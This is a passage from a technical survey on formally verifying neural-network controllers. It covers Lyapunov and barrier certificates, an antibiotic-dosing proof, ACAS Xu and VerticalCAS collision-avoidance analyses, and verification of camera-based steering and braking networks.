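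These conditions also assume that the controller knows the true state. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) note in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* that one extension of barrier functions to estimated states requires a bound on the estimation error, and that a valid function may not exist if the bound is too large.

### Turning the conditions into a query

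To check a Lyapunov function, a solver looks for a state that violates one of the conditions. The natural region for this search is a sublevel set, which is usually curved, whereas α,β-CROWN accepts only boxes. Requiring V to decrease throughout a box around the sublevel set would be sound, but Li and colleagues point out that this check is likely to fail even for a valid function. They instead use a condition with two alternatives. For every state x in the box, either

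- V(x) ≥ ρ, so that x is outside the set under examination, or
- V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x) and x′ is also in the box.

The last requirement prevents the system from jumping out of the box to a state where V is small but nobody has checked the conditions.

The equilibrium causes a different difficulty because there is no margin for error there. For x′ = 0.5x and V = x², the change in V over one step is 0.25x² − x². If a verifier bounds the two terms separately for x between a and b, its upper bound on the change is 0.25b² − a², which is negative only if b is less than twice a. Ten boxes are enough to cover the range from 0.001 to 1, but any box that contains zero fails, however small. Tighter methods would handle this simple formula, but a network's bounds are rarely exact.

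Verifiers therefore leave out a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium. Li and colleagues' continuous-time condition covers only states where V lies between two levels, c1 and c2. It also requires the plant's state to move inwards wherever the set V ≤ c2 meets the edge of the box. The proof shows that every trajectory starting with V ≤ c2 reaches the region with V ≤ c1 and stays there, but not that it converges to the equilibrium. This makes no difference to a safety argument if the inner region contains no hazard.

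### Learning a function from counterexamples

For simple plants, engineers can often write down a barrier or Lyapunov function by hand. For others, they can train a neural network to represent one. Training alone checks the conditions only at sampled states, so Chang and colleagues paired it with the SMT solver dReal in a loop:

1. A training program adjusts V and the controller to reduce the violations at a sample of states.
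2. dReal searches the whole region, apart from a small ball around the equilibrium, for a state where V ≤ 0 or dV/dt ≥ 0.
3. If dReal finds such a state, the program adds it to the sample and training resumes.
4. If dReal proves that there is none, the loop ends.

This is counterexample-guided synthesis. Training reduces the average of max(0, −V(x)) + max(0, dV/dt) over the sample, plus V(0)². This sum is zero for any true Lyapunov function, but it can also be zero for a false one if the sample misses the violations, so the loop needs a solver.

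dReal's "delta-sat" answers may include states that only nearly violate the conditions. They do no harm here because they only become extra training points, and the proof relies only on the final "unsat" answer.

Chang and colleagues used tanh networks for V because computing its rate of change requires a derivative, which a ReLU does not have at zero. Their controllers were nearly always linear, and training started from a standard linear design. They tested the method on tasks such as landing a drone, steering a wheeled vehicle along a path and balancing a robot with several links. They report significantly larger regions of attraction than linear and polynomial methods produce.

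*Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021) used one neural network as the controller, another as the Lyapunov function and a third to approximate the plant. With ReLU-type networks and discrete time, the Lyapunov condition becomes piecewise linear, so a MILP solver can check it. The proof applies to the network that approximates the plant, and it carries over to the original equations only if somebody also bounds the difference between the two.

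Both early methods reached six state dimensions, the first with a humanoid and the second with a quadrotor. But Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024) note in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* that training took hours and the regions were small. This doesn't contradict the comparison by Chang and colleagues, since a region can be larger than a linear method's and still be too small to be useful.

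### Why the loop gets harder with more dimensions

Yang and colleagues use a value function, which gives the worst constraint violation the system will ever reach from a given state. If positive values mean a violation, the states with a value of zero or less form an invariant set. Older methods compute this function on a grid. At 100 points per dimension, the grid has 10,000 points in two dimensions and a trillion in six. A neural network needs no grid, but its approximation errors can make the set invalid.

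They found three obstacles to correcting such a network with counterexamples. In many dimensions, the remaining counterexamples become very sparse and therefore hard to find. Each proof attempt also takes longer, and a fairly small network for a four-dimensional system took more than two hours. The third obstacle is that retraining tends to shrink the set, because the conditions are easier to satisfy on a smaller one. In some of their experiments the set disappeared. An empty set satisfies the second and third premises, so a training program that penalises only violations does not prevent this.

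Their method, Cersyve, removes counterexamples in batches with a gradient-based search along the edge of the set before it calls the MILP solver, which finds only one at a time. To counter the shrinkage, training rewards the network for including any state that meets the constraints and enters the set at the next step, since such a state is also safe. Another training term makes neighbouring states more likely to share the same ReLU phases, which leaves the solver fewer cases to check. Yang and colleagues obtained verified functions for all nine of their test tasks.

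These tasks became the cersyve benchmark in the yearly verification competition. Kaulen and colleagues report that the tasks have two to six state dimensions and networks with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. Each task has one network from before the correction stage and one from after it. Ladner and colleagues report that three tools decided every cersyve instance in the 2026 competition, with an average time limit of 90 seconds. That limit is far below the two hours that Yang and colleagues had reported, although the networks may not be comparable.

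LSNC-ReLU, a Lyapunov benchmark, is even smaller, with six inputs and 275 parameters. It models a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, with a shallow ReLU network replacing the plant's equations. Each query covers a randomly chosen ring of states between two levels of V.

An invariance property can be hard to verify even for a network with 4,000 parameters, although verifiers can handle image classifiers with millions. The property covers the whole permitted state space instead of a small region around one image, so nearly every neuron that ever changes phase is unstable. The solver must also process the controller, the plant and two copies of the function, one for the current state and one for the next. Where the function barely changes from one step to the next, the solver has to bound a small difference between two large numbers.

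A partial result is also worth less here than in classifier verification, where proofs of robustness for 95 of 100 images are valid regardless of the other five. If a barrier function fails at a single state, the system may leave the set there, and the argument no longer covers what happens afterwards. Sometimes a smaller sublevel set excludes the bad state, but otherwise the engineer has to retrain.

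### Training with the verifier's own bounds

Li and colleagues list two further drawbacks of training on counterexamples. It typically needs a specially designed starting point, and the final network may be hard to verify even if it is correct. They recommend certified training, which is also used for image classifiers. The training program divides the region into boxes and penalises the worst violation that α,β-CROWN's bounds allow in each box, rather than violations at individual states. It splits boxes with loose bounds further as training proceeds. This works because the bounds consist of ordinary matrix operations, so gradient descent can improve them directly, whereas dReal provides only a verdict and a state. For the quadrotor in a vertical plane, certified training produced a network that was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples.

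Some methods still use counterexamples. *Neural-NPV Control* (2026) trains a controller and a Lyapunov function that both depend on the plant's parameters, so one design covers a range of parameter values. It searches for counterexamples over states and parameters together, then enlarges the region of attraction in a second stage. The controller needs the current parameter values as inputs, and each parameter adds a dimension to the search.

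*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) builds on the method by Yang and colleagues and looks for counterexamples spread across the state space. These counterexamples give a better picture than isolated ones of the shape of the region where the function fails. The closed-loop model is a network fitted to sampled data, so even a perfect proof would be subject to that model's errors.

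Another option is to accept the approximation error and measure it. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) alternates between training and proof until a solver confirms that the network satisfies the value function's defining equations to within a fixed tolerance. An engineer can then enlarge the computed unsafe set enough to cover the error. However, the equations cover a fixed period, so the proof holds only for that period.

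### Deriving the network's property from a proved envelope

All the methods so far require the verifier to process the plant. VerSAILLE, from *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024), instead uses a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof, to handle the plant. Differential dynamic logic is a formal language for systems that combine programs with differential equations. An engineer uses it to describe a control envelope, which specifies the permitted commands in each state. The engineer then proves that any controller that stays within the envelope keeps the system safe for ever.

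The car from the start of this section shows how this works. Suppose that every half second the controller chooses between braking and holding its speed. With distance d and speed v, the invariant set is d ≥ v²/10. Braking is always permitted, while holding the speed for half a second uses up 0.5v metres and is permitted only if

d − 0.5v ≥ v²/10.

At 20 metres per second, the car must therefore start to brake if the obstacle is less than 50 metres away. Once the engineer has proved the envelope safe, the plant's equations are no longer needed. The only property left to prove is about the network, which must command braking in every state of the invariant set that violates the inequality above. If an open-loop verifier proves this, the safety guarantee also holds for the network, with no time limit.

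The property contains v², whereas most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. VerSAILLE's developers therefore built a second method, Mosaic, which is sound and complete for polynomial properties of piecewise linear networks. They implemented it for ReLU networks in the tool N³V, which they applied to airborne collision avoidance, among other cases. The engineer still has to design the envelope and prove it safe, and many existing networks do not stay within one. The developers call the shortage of networks that are safe in this sense the current bottleneck.

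### Vancomycert: an antibiotic without an overdose

*Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) divides the work similarly for drug dosing. Too much vancomycin, an antibiotic for severe infections, can damage the kidneys, and too little may leave the infection untreated. A neural network chooses a dose every 12 hours, and the property to prove is that the drug's concentration in the blood never exceeds a limit, C_safe, however many doses the patient receives.

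The patient model treats the body as a single volume. After a dose D, the concentration t hours later is

C(D, t) = D·ka / (Vd·(ka − ke)) · (e^(−ke·t) − e^(−ka·t)),

where ka is the rate at which the body absorbs the drug, ke the rate at which it eliminates it, and Vd the volume in which the drug spreads. The concentration rises to a peak at t = ln(ka/ke)/(ka − ke) and then falls. The contributions of several doses add up.

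The peak is proportional to the dose, so a dose D raises the concentration by at most m·D, where m depends only on the three constants. If c is the concentration just before a dose and f(c) is the dose that the network chooses, the network's property is

c + m·f(c) ≤ C_safe.

For example, suppose ka = 1 and ke = 0.1 per hour, Vd = 50 litres and the limit is 20 milligrams per litre. These values are illustrative and don't come from the study. The peak comes after about 2.6 hours, and m is about 0.0155. With 8 milligrams per litre already in the blood, the dose must not exceed about 775 milligrams.

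Induction over the doses proves that this property is enough. If the interval between doses is at least as long as the time to the peak, the contributions of all earlier doses are falling when the next dose arrives. From then on they add up to at most c, and the new dose adds at most C_safe − c. The total therefore stays within the limit until the following dose, when the same argument applies. Sirman and colleagues formalised this proof in the proof assistant Rocq, formerly called Coq. The exponentials appear only in this proof, while the network's property is linear.

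The network has five inputs (concentration, body temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight) and two hidden layers of 128 and 64 ReLUs. Sirman and colleagues trained it on 50 simulated patients whose doses came from a simple set of rules. They wrote the property once, in a language called Vehicle, which translates it into queries for Marabou and a statement for Rocq. Marabou checks the property for all concentrations up to the limit, temperatures from 36.5 to 40 °C, white cell counts from 7,500 to 20,000 per microlitre, ages from 18 to 89 and weights from 50 to 100 kilograms.

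Rocq does not check Marabou's result, because Vehicle does not yet pass on a proof certificate. The network's property instead enters the Rocq proof as an axiom, a statement that the proof assistant accepts without proof. Sirman and colleagues acknowledge that a bug in Marabou or in the translation could invalidate the conclusion.

They also had to adjust the property near the limit. At c = C_safe the only safe dose is zero, but the network's output is always slightly positive, because Marabou cannot handle some of the strict inequalities the original property would produce. In the top 1 per cent of the concentration range, they therefore require only that the dose stay below a small number, and treat any such dose as zero. A real device would also have to round these doses down to zero.

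The theorem holds for patients who start with none of the drug in their blood, but it has a gap for those who already have some. The formula for the total concentration adds up the doses given during treatment but leaves out what remains of the starting concentration. With the illustrative constants, a patient who starts at 15 milligrams per litre still has about 4.5 after 12 hours. If the first dose was zero, the formula gives a concentration of zero at that point and permits a second dose that raises it by 20, so the true peak could be about 23.5. The gap looks easy to close. The missing term only falls, so the same induction should work once the formula includes it, provided that the network receives the true concentration.

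Other limits come from the model. The proof assumes that the three constants, which are fixed in advance for each patient, are correct. If the volume in the example were 40 litres instead of 50, the dose of 775 milligrams would take the concentration to 23 instead of 20. The proof also stops covering patients as they recover, because a healthy white cell count is often below 7,500. Finally, the model describes a drug taken by mouth, but doctors treat severe infections by giving vancomycin into a vein, because the gut absorbs very little of it.

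The property rules out overdoses but not doses too small to work, so a network that gave almost no drug would satisfy it. Sirman and colleagues did not evaluate how well their network treats patients.

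## Aircraft collision avoidance: what proofs about the network left open about the aircraft

Large commercial aircraft must carry TCAS, a system that warns pilots of a possible mid-air collision and advises them how to avoid it. ACAS X is a newer family of such systems. One version, ACAS Xa, advises pilots on board large aircraft to climb or descend and is now an international standard. Another version, ACAS Xu, advises turns for unmanned aircraft.

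ACAS X uses a large table of scores to choose its advisories. Its designers divide all possible encounters into a grid of states and score every advisory in every state. The score combines the immediate penalty for an advisory, such as the penalty for an unnecessary alert, with the expected penalty for what may follow, above all a near mid-air collision. The table for ACAS Xu takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which may be too much for the certified computers on board.

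Researchers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the scores. The early prototype has 45 networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. There is one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of τ, the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation. Each network has six layers of 50 ReLUs and five inputs, which describe the aircraft carrying the system (the ownship) and the other aircraft (the intruder):

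- ρ, the distance between them in feet
- θ, the direction of the intruder relative to the ownship's heading
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the ownship's
- v_own and v_int, their speeds in feet per second

The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", weak left and right turns (1.5 degrees per second), and strong left and right turns (3 degrees per second).

### The ten properties of 2017

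Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks and checked them with Reluplex. Property 3 covers an intruder directly ahead and approaching, with angles in radians:

"Clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score when the intruder is 1500 to 1800 feet away (ρ), its bearing is within 0.06 radians of the ownship's heading (θ), its heading relative to the ownship's is at least 3.10 radians (ψ), and the ownship and intruder are flying at no less than 980 and 960 feet per second respectively (v_own and v_int).

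Property 5 covers a nearby intruder approaching from the left:

250 ≤ ρ ≤ 400, 0.2 ≤ θ ≤ 0.4, −π ≤ ψ ≤ −π + 0.005, 100 ≤ v_own ≤ 400, 0 ≤ v_int ≤ 400
⇒ "strong right" has the lowest score.

The table gives the results for all ten. The times are totals over the networks that Reluplex decided.

| Property | Networks | Verdict | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: "clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 |
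| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 refuted | 23 |
| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | All proved | 7.8 |
| 4. Slower intruder ahead, flying the same way: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | All proved | 3.5 |
| 5. Nearby intruder from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5.4 |
| 6. Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 50 |
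| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Refuted | 11 |
| 9. Nearby intruder after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Proved | 28 |
| 10. Far-away intruder: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 5.5 |

Katz and colleagues later judged the 35 violations of property 2 acceptable. The networks tend strongly to repeat the previous advisory, so after advising a turn they may continue to advise one even when the intruder is far away. The violation of property 8 was a real discrepancy between the network and the table. It had already appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

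Reluplex also tested whether small changes to the inputs of one network could alter its advice. At three of five arbitrary points, no change of up to 0.1 in any input altered the advice, but at the other two a change of 0.05 did. The slowest of these proofs took four hours. The best verifiers now settle all the ACAS Xu queries in the yearly competition within its 116-second limit, so speed is no longer the main limitation.

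### Why these properties do not rule out a collision

Property 5 applies to a network for τ = 0, when the aircraft have lost their vertical separation. It covers distances of 250 to 400 feet, below the 500-foot limit for a near mid-air collision. Every state it covers is therefore in the hazard set, so the proof shows only what the network advises once the hazard has occurred.

In property 3, the aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more and start at most 1,800 feet apart, so they meet in less than a second. In that time, a strong turn moves the ownship sideways by only about 20 feet. If τ is 0, they will pass well within 500 feet of each other. If τ is at least 1 second, they will pass before they lose vertical separation. The advisory makes no practical difference in either case.

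Most of the other properties limit unnecessary alerts. None of the ten covers a sequence of advisories, so a network could satisfy them all and still alternate between "strong left" and "strong right" until the aircraft collide. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) call such properties sanity checks that do not guarantee safety over time.

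### VerticalCAS: every advisory that a state might receive

Some versions of ACAS X were still under development and not public, so Julian and Kochenderfer built two open-source research systems inspired by early versions. VerticalCAS advises climbs and descents, and HorizontalCAS advises turns. Proofs about these systems do not apply to ACAS X itself.

Their method, introduced in *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (2019), divides the possible states into cells. For each cell, the network verifier ReluVal finds every advisory the network might give there. The method then treats each of these advisories as possible from every state in the cell. It computes the possible states one second later, marks every cell they touch, and repeats the process from the marked cells. If the set of marked cells stops changing and contains no hazard,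 the system is safe for all time.

VerticalCAS has nine networks, one for each previous advisory, each with five layers of 25 ReLUs. They compress a 1.22-gigabyte table to 103 kilobytes and give the same advisory as the table 94.9 per cent of the time. The analysis covered altitude differences of up to 3,000 feet, climb and descent rates of up to 2,500 feet per minute, and the last 40 seconds before the aircraft lose their horizontal separation. It assumed the intruder flies level. ReluVal needed 5.5 hours of processor time for the 653,600 cells.

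The result depends on how precisely the pilot follows the advice. In the basic model, a pilot told to climb accelerates upwards at exactly 12.2 feet per second squared (13.4 for the stronger advisories), and one told "clear of conflict" may accelerate by up to 3 in either direction. Under these assumptions, the aircraft are at least 390 feet apart vertically when they lose their horizontal separation. Julian and Kochenderfer then widened every acceleration range by the same amount. When that amount was 5 feet per second squared, the guaranteed vertical separation was 101 feet, one foot more than the hazard threshold. At 6, it was 12 feet and the proof failed, though the aircraft may not actually be able to reach the hazard.

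For a pilot told "clear of conflict", the widest range of accelerations for which safety could be proved is narrower than the range used to design VerticalCAS. The design model allows this pilot to accelerate at up to 10.7 feet per second squared, compared with 8 in the proof. It also allows the intruder to accelerate. Designers can weight extreme behaviour by its probability when they compute the scores, but a proof has to cover it however unlikely it is.

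A pilot delay of up to three seconds is a bigger problem. If the intruder is slightly above the ownship, the system may advise a descent while the pilot is still following an earlier instruction to climb. Once the ownship has climbed past the intruder's altitude, the system may reverse its advice and tell the pilot to climb, just as the pilot starts to descend. The analysis found near mid-air collisions of this kind, which disappeared when Julian and Kochenderfer added a rule that prevents a second reversal.

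### One pilot is safe, another is not

The closed-loop tool comparison by Sasaki and colleagues includes a version of VerticalCAS with 20 ReLUs per layer. The ownship starts 129 to 133 feet above the intruder, descending towards it at 19.5, 22.5, 25.5 or 28.5 feet per second. It must be more than 100 feet above or below the intruder at the end of each of the next ten seconds. For most advisories, the pilot can choose between three accelerations. If the advice is "do not descend", for example, the pilot can accelerate upwards at g/4, 7g/24 or g/3, where g is 32.2 feet per second squared.

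The property should hold for every choice the pilot could make, but the tools analysed only one fixed rule at a time. Under these rules, the pilot either always takes the middle acceleration or always takes the worst one, which brings the ownship closest to the intruder.

| Initial descent rate (feet per second) | Middle acceleration | Worst acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | Proved | Proved |
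| 22.5 | Proved | Violated |
| 25.5 | Violated | Violated |
| 28.5 | Violated | Violated |

CORA and CROWN-Reach agreed on all eight verdicts. JuliaReach analysed only the middle acceleration and gave the same four verdicts for it.

The problem's equations show that little separates the two pilots at 22.5 feet per second. Suppose the system advises "do not descend" from the first second, and the ownship starts 129 feet above the intruder. The next table gives the ownship's height above the intruder in feet.

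| Time (seconds) | Middle, 7g/24 | Worst, g/4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 129.0 | 129.0 |
| 1 | 111.2 | 110.5 |
| 2 | 102.8 | 100.1 |
| 3 | 103.8 | 97.7 |

The first pilot stops the descent just in time. The second pilot's upward acceleration is only 1.3 feet per second squared lower, and the aircraft comes too close.

A violation under one permitted rule refutes the property for all pilots, so the full property is false for the three faster descents. It remains open for the slowest, because choosing the worst acceleration at each step may not produce the worst encounter. A different choice could change the next advisory and lead to a smaller separation later. Three choices per second allow up to 59,049 sequences over ten seconds, and the tools checked one for each rule.

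These violations are not yet near mid-air collisions, because the tested property considers only altitude and the aircraft start 25 seconds away from losing horizontal separation. Julian and Kochenderfer counted a small altitude difference as a hazard only once horizontal separation was lost, so their proofs do not contradict these violations.

### HorizontalCAS: proofs at fixed speeds

Turns are harder to analyse than climbs because their equations contain sines and cosines. Julian and Kochenderfer fixed the ownship's speed at 200 feet per second and the intruder's at 185. They also retrained the 40 networks of HorizontalCAS to take the intruder's position as x and y coordinates, because distances and angles gave looser bounds. The analysis needed 74.1 million cells and 227 hours of processor time.

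They proved that the aircraft always stay at least 1,046 feet apart if the intruder flies straight and the ownship turns at exactly the advised rate. The proof failed when they allowed even slightly different turn rates. They then rebuilt the score table with a lower penalty for alerts and trained new networks on it. The new networks were safe with turn-rate deviations of up to 0.2 degrees per second by either aircraft, but gave more alerts.

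The analysis also failed after two other changes. When both aircraft had the same speed, it could not rule out a near mid-air collision. Julian and Kochenderfer attribute this to cells that let the intruder come closer than it really could. They add that this method cannot produce a proof if the intruder can manoeuvre at least as well as the ownship, because it could chase the ownship into a collision. With an error of up to 5 per cent in the measured position, many cells could receive either "strong left" or "strong right" whatever the previous advisory, so the analysis had to allow for endless reversals.

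### Searching backwards from a collision

Several studies have analysed collision-avoidance networks in the closed loop, and *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) lists four that used reachability analysis. But most work on the ACAS Xu prototype was open-loop, and the closed-loop proofs covered only particular scenarios with small sets of starting states. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) attempted a proof for the prototype's whole operating range, with all 45 original networks.

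Their assumptions favoured the system. Sensors are perfect, the ownship follows each advisory exactly and at once, and the intruder flies straight at a constant speed. The ownship can fly at 100 to 1,200 feet per second and the intruder at 0 to 1,200. Every encounter begins with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, outside the system's range.

Bak and Tran first changed the system so that it rounds the state to a grid before each evaluation. The networks then receive only finitely many different inputs, and a program can run them instead of analysing their neurons. The search starts from the hazard set, divided into small parts, and works backwards:

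1. For one part and one turn command, compute exactly which states lead there in one second.
2. Keep only the states where the networks would give that command.
3. Repeat from the remaining states.

The rounded system has an unsafe encounter if any such chain reaches a permitted starting state, and is safe if every chain ends before reaching one. Working backwards avoids analysing the many encounters that never come near a collision.

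With a coarse grid, the hazard set had 1,267,200 parts. The search usually found an unsafe encounter in less than a minute. When Bak and Tran replayed it without rounding, the original system failed too. In one case, a slow ownship turned as soon as the intruder came into range but could not get out of the way in time. A longer range might prevent this. Another case is more worrying because the ownship was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back.

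They then restricted the speeds to look for conditions under which the system is safe.

| Speeds examined (feet per second) | Result |
|---|---|
| Full ranges | Unsafe encounters in the original system |
| Ownship at 1,000 to 1,200 | Rounded system proved safe |
| Ownship at 950 to 1,000 | Unsafe encounter in the original system, with the ownship at 964.1 |
| Slow intruder, any ownship speed | Unsafe encounters in the original system, including one with the intruder at 390.1 |

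In the last encounter, the advice changed from "weak left" to "strong right" a few seconds before the near mid-air collision. At that moment, the angle to the intruder jumped from −π to π. These values describe the same direction but lie at opposite ends of the network's input range for the angle. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause.

The safety proof took 32 minutes and covers only the system with rounding. Without rounding, a network could give different advice between two grid points. Engineers could make the proof apply by including the rounding in the installed system, which would then behave like a large lookup table while storing only the networks.

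The analysis also checks the separation only once a second, but at a closing speed of 2,400 feet per second, two aircraft can cross the 1,000-foot-wide hazard zone in less than half a second. Bak and Tran note that standard methods could extend the analysis to the time between checks by enlarging the sets.

They compared their method with testing by running 100 batches of 1.5 million random simulations each for aircraft at the same altitude, and another 100 for aircraft whose altitude difference was shrinking. The same-altitude batches averaged 17 unsafe encounters each, and the shrinking-difference batches averaged 0.07. No simulated failure in the latter involved an ownship faster than 343 feet per second, but the backward search had found a failure at 964.1.

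Developers often judge such a system by comparing the number of near mid-air collisions in simulations with and without it. A system can reduce that number and still cause some that would not otherwise have happened, as in the encounter where the ownship turned back.

Bak and Tran also analysed the ACAS Xu networks at the two fixed speeds used for HorizontalCAS and proved the system with rounded inputs safe in 60.6 seconds. Their server had 128 virtual processors, so the proof took at most about two hours of processor time, compared with 227 hours for HorizontalCAS. The ACAS Xu networks are larger, but the HorizontalCAS proof covers networks that receive unrounded inputs.

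### Where a proof fails: falling back on the table

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* applies VerSAILLE, a method for proving that a network stays within a safe control envelope, to a research benchmark for vertical collision avoidance. The method can reuse existing safety proofs, and earlier researchers had verified control envelopes for ACAS X. In some scenarios, VerSAILLE proved the network safe for an unlimited time. In the others, it found all regions of states where the network violates the property derived from the envelope.

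The cell-based analysis of VerticalCAS could also prove safety for all time, but a failed proof did not show whether the network or the cells caused the failure. VerSAILLE's counterexamples are real violations of the envelope, but they do not necessarily lead to a collision, because an envelope may forbid some safe commands.

VerSAILLE's developers suggest using these regions to retrain the network or to build a fallback controller. For ACAS X, the obvious fallback is the table that the networks were meant to replace. An aircraft could store only the parts of the table that cover the unproved regions, which would preserve most of the memory saving if those regions are small.

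The combined system would still need its own closed-loop proof, because control could switch back and forth between the table and the networks during an encounter. The table's advice may not be safe everywhere either. Katz and colleagues mention an earlier formal analysis of an ACAS X table, intended to identify the regions where collisions cannot occur. Outside such regions, replacing the network's advice with the table's would not by itself restore the guarantee.

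## Networks that see: stating and proving safety when the input is a camera image

The collision-avoidance networks take distances, angles and speeds as inputs, so an engineer can describe a set of encounters by giving each input lower and upper limits. This doesn't work for a network that steers by camera. For a taxiing aircraft, the hazard is leaving the runway, which might mean being more than 10 metres from the centre line. But the network receives only pixel values, and nobody has a formula for "all images the camera could produce 3 metres left of the centre line".

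Write the image as o = h(s, ξ), where s is the state and ξ stands for everything else that affects the image, such as lighting, weather and skid marks. One step of the closed loop is then

s′ = f(s, π(h(s, ξ))).

Engineers know the plant f and the network π, but not the camera function h. In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) point out that images of a car 5 metres ahead vary with the car's appearance, the weather and other objects on the road. Allowing every pixel to take any value would include all these images, but also a black frame, from which no controller could steer.

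### Robust to pixel changes, or safe?

Most proofs about image classifiers cover the set of images made by changing each pixel of a real image by a small amount. This set is easy to define, but robustness over it is neither sufficient nor necessary for system safety.

A network that always reports "on the centre line, heading straight" is perfectly robust, because its output is the same for every image. But an aircraft relying on it that starts on the centre line at 5 metres per second, with its heading 5 degrees off, would leave the runway after about 23 seconds. A more realistic network could be robust around every test image and still misread a runway with a long shadow across it, because the shadow changes many pixels by a large amount.

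A car that needs 40 metres to stop might use a network that brakes when an obstacle appears to be less than 60 metres away. Near 60 metres, a tiny change to a few pixels can switch the command, so the network is not robust there. The car is still safe if every image taken within 50 metres of the obstacle makes the network brake. Any network that switches between two commands as the image gradually changes has images near which it is not robust.

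### A generator in place of the camera

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) trained a second network to stand in for the camera. (Sydney Katz, who led this study, is a different researcher from Guy Katz, who led the work on Reluplex.) They used a conditional generative adversarial network, in which a generator produces images for a given state and a discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones. The two train against each other until the generator's images look realistic.

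The generator has four inputs. Two are state variables: the aircraft's distance p from the centre line and its heading error θ. The other two are latent variables, which account for differences between images taken in the same state, such as whether a dash of the centre line is in view. The generator's output is a greyscale image of 8 by 16 pixels, which goes straight into the network that estimates p and θ. The steering angle is

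φ = −0.74 × estimated p − 0.44 × estimated θ,

with angles in degrees. Joining the two networks gives one network with four inputs instead of 128, and the input region is a box again.

The training data were 10,000 images from a flight simulator, all from a 200-metre stretch of one runway. Katz and colleagues then ran a cell-based analysis like the one for VerticalCAS, with 16,384 cells. For each cell, they computed the range of steering angles over all permitted latent values. They proved two properties of the joined system:

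- The aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position on it if the heading error is reasonably small. The analysis was inconclusive where the aircraft starts near the edge and points outwards, probably because it has too little room to turn.
- If the aircraft starts on the runway with a heading error of at most 10 degrees, it reaches a small region around the centre line within 16 seconds and stays there, with no time limit.

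Cai and colleagues later repeated the second analysis with the same method, and their reachable set took 22 seconds to settle. The original method loses the dependence between the steering angle and the state, and rounds the result outwards to whole cells after every step. They reduced the resulting error by keeping the dependence and joining two steps into one larger network, which cut the final set from 661 cells to 240.

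The yearly verification competition uses the same joined network in a benchmark called LinearizeNN. Kaulen and colleagues describe its property as

A·x + b + lower margin ≤ network output ≤ A·x + b + upper margin,

with a different linear formula A·x + b for each region of inputs x. If a verifier proves this for every region, a closed-loop tool can analyse the linear formulas plus a bounded error instead of a network with 203,000 parameters.

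### Do the generated images cover the real ones?

These proofs cover only images that the generator can produce, and a real camera may produce others. Katz and colleagues therefore measured how well the generator covers its training data. For each training image, they used a verifier to find the closest image that the generator can produce in the same state. A distance of 1 corresponds to changing one pixel from black to white, though the difference is usually spread over the whole image. With this measure, they found a faulty generator that produced only views between the dashes of the centre line.

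The measure cannot show how well the generator matches images taken at a different runway, in rain or at night. A close match also doesn't guarantee a similar steering command. One remedy is to allow pixel noise on the generated images. If every real image were within a distance r of a generated image for the same state, a proof that allowed noise of up to size r would cover the real images too. Katz and colleagues left combining the generator with pixel noise to future work. No finite sample can establish that every real image is within r of a generated one.

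After their first verification runs, Katz and colleagues narrowed the range of each latent variable from [−1, 1] to [−0.8, 0.8], because the generator often produced unrealistic images near the limits. This removed 36 per cent of the latent region but barely affected the match with the training images, so the change seems reasonable. However, the proof covers a set chosen partly in response to earlier results.

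Cai and colleagues accept that a proof about generated images does not guarantee safety in the real world, but argue that it adds something to simulations and tests. However, a generator trained on simulated images can differ from the simulator, which can differ from reality.

### From taxiing to emergency braking

Cai and colleagues also analysed a car that must stop before it hits a stationary vehicle. The state is the car's distance from that vehicle, up to 60 metres, and its speed, up to 30 metres per second. A network uses an image of 32 by 32 pixels to estimate the distance, and the controller updates its braking command 20 times a second. They divided the state space into 10,000 cells.

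Analysing one step at a time did not prove any cell safe, not even one in which the car is almost 60 metres from the obstacle and moving at no more than 0.3 metres per second. Such a car moves at most 1.5 centimetres in one step, but each cell is 60 centimetres long, and rounding outwards adds the whole next cell. After enough steps, the computed set reaches the obstacle. Joining three steps into one network reduced the rounding and proved 2,669 cells safe. Simulations found 3,463 unsafe cells, and the remaining 3,868 were undecided.

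Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, who developed the closed-loop tool CLIPPER, settled all of them in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026). They first looked for violations by sampling, then computed reachable sets forwards from the start and, where these were too large, backwards from a collision. The backward analysis proved 3,774 cells safe, more than half of all those proved safe.

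| Camera model and study | GPU-hours | Proved safe | Unsafe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale generator, Cai and colleagues | 374 | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Same generator, Akinwande and colleagues | 1,043 | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| Colour world model, Akinwande and colleagues | 550 | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

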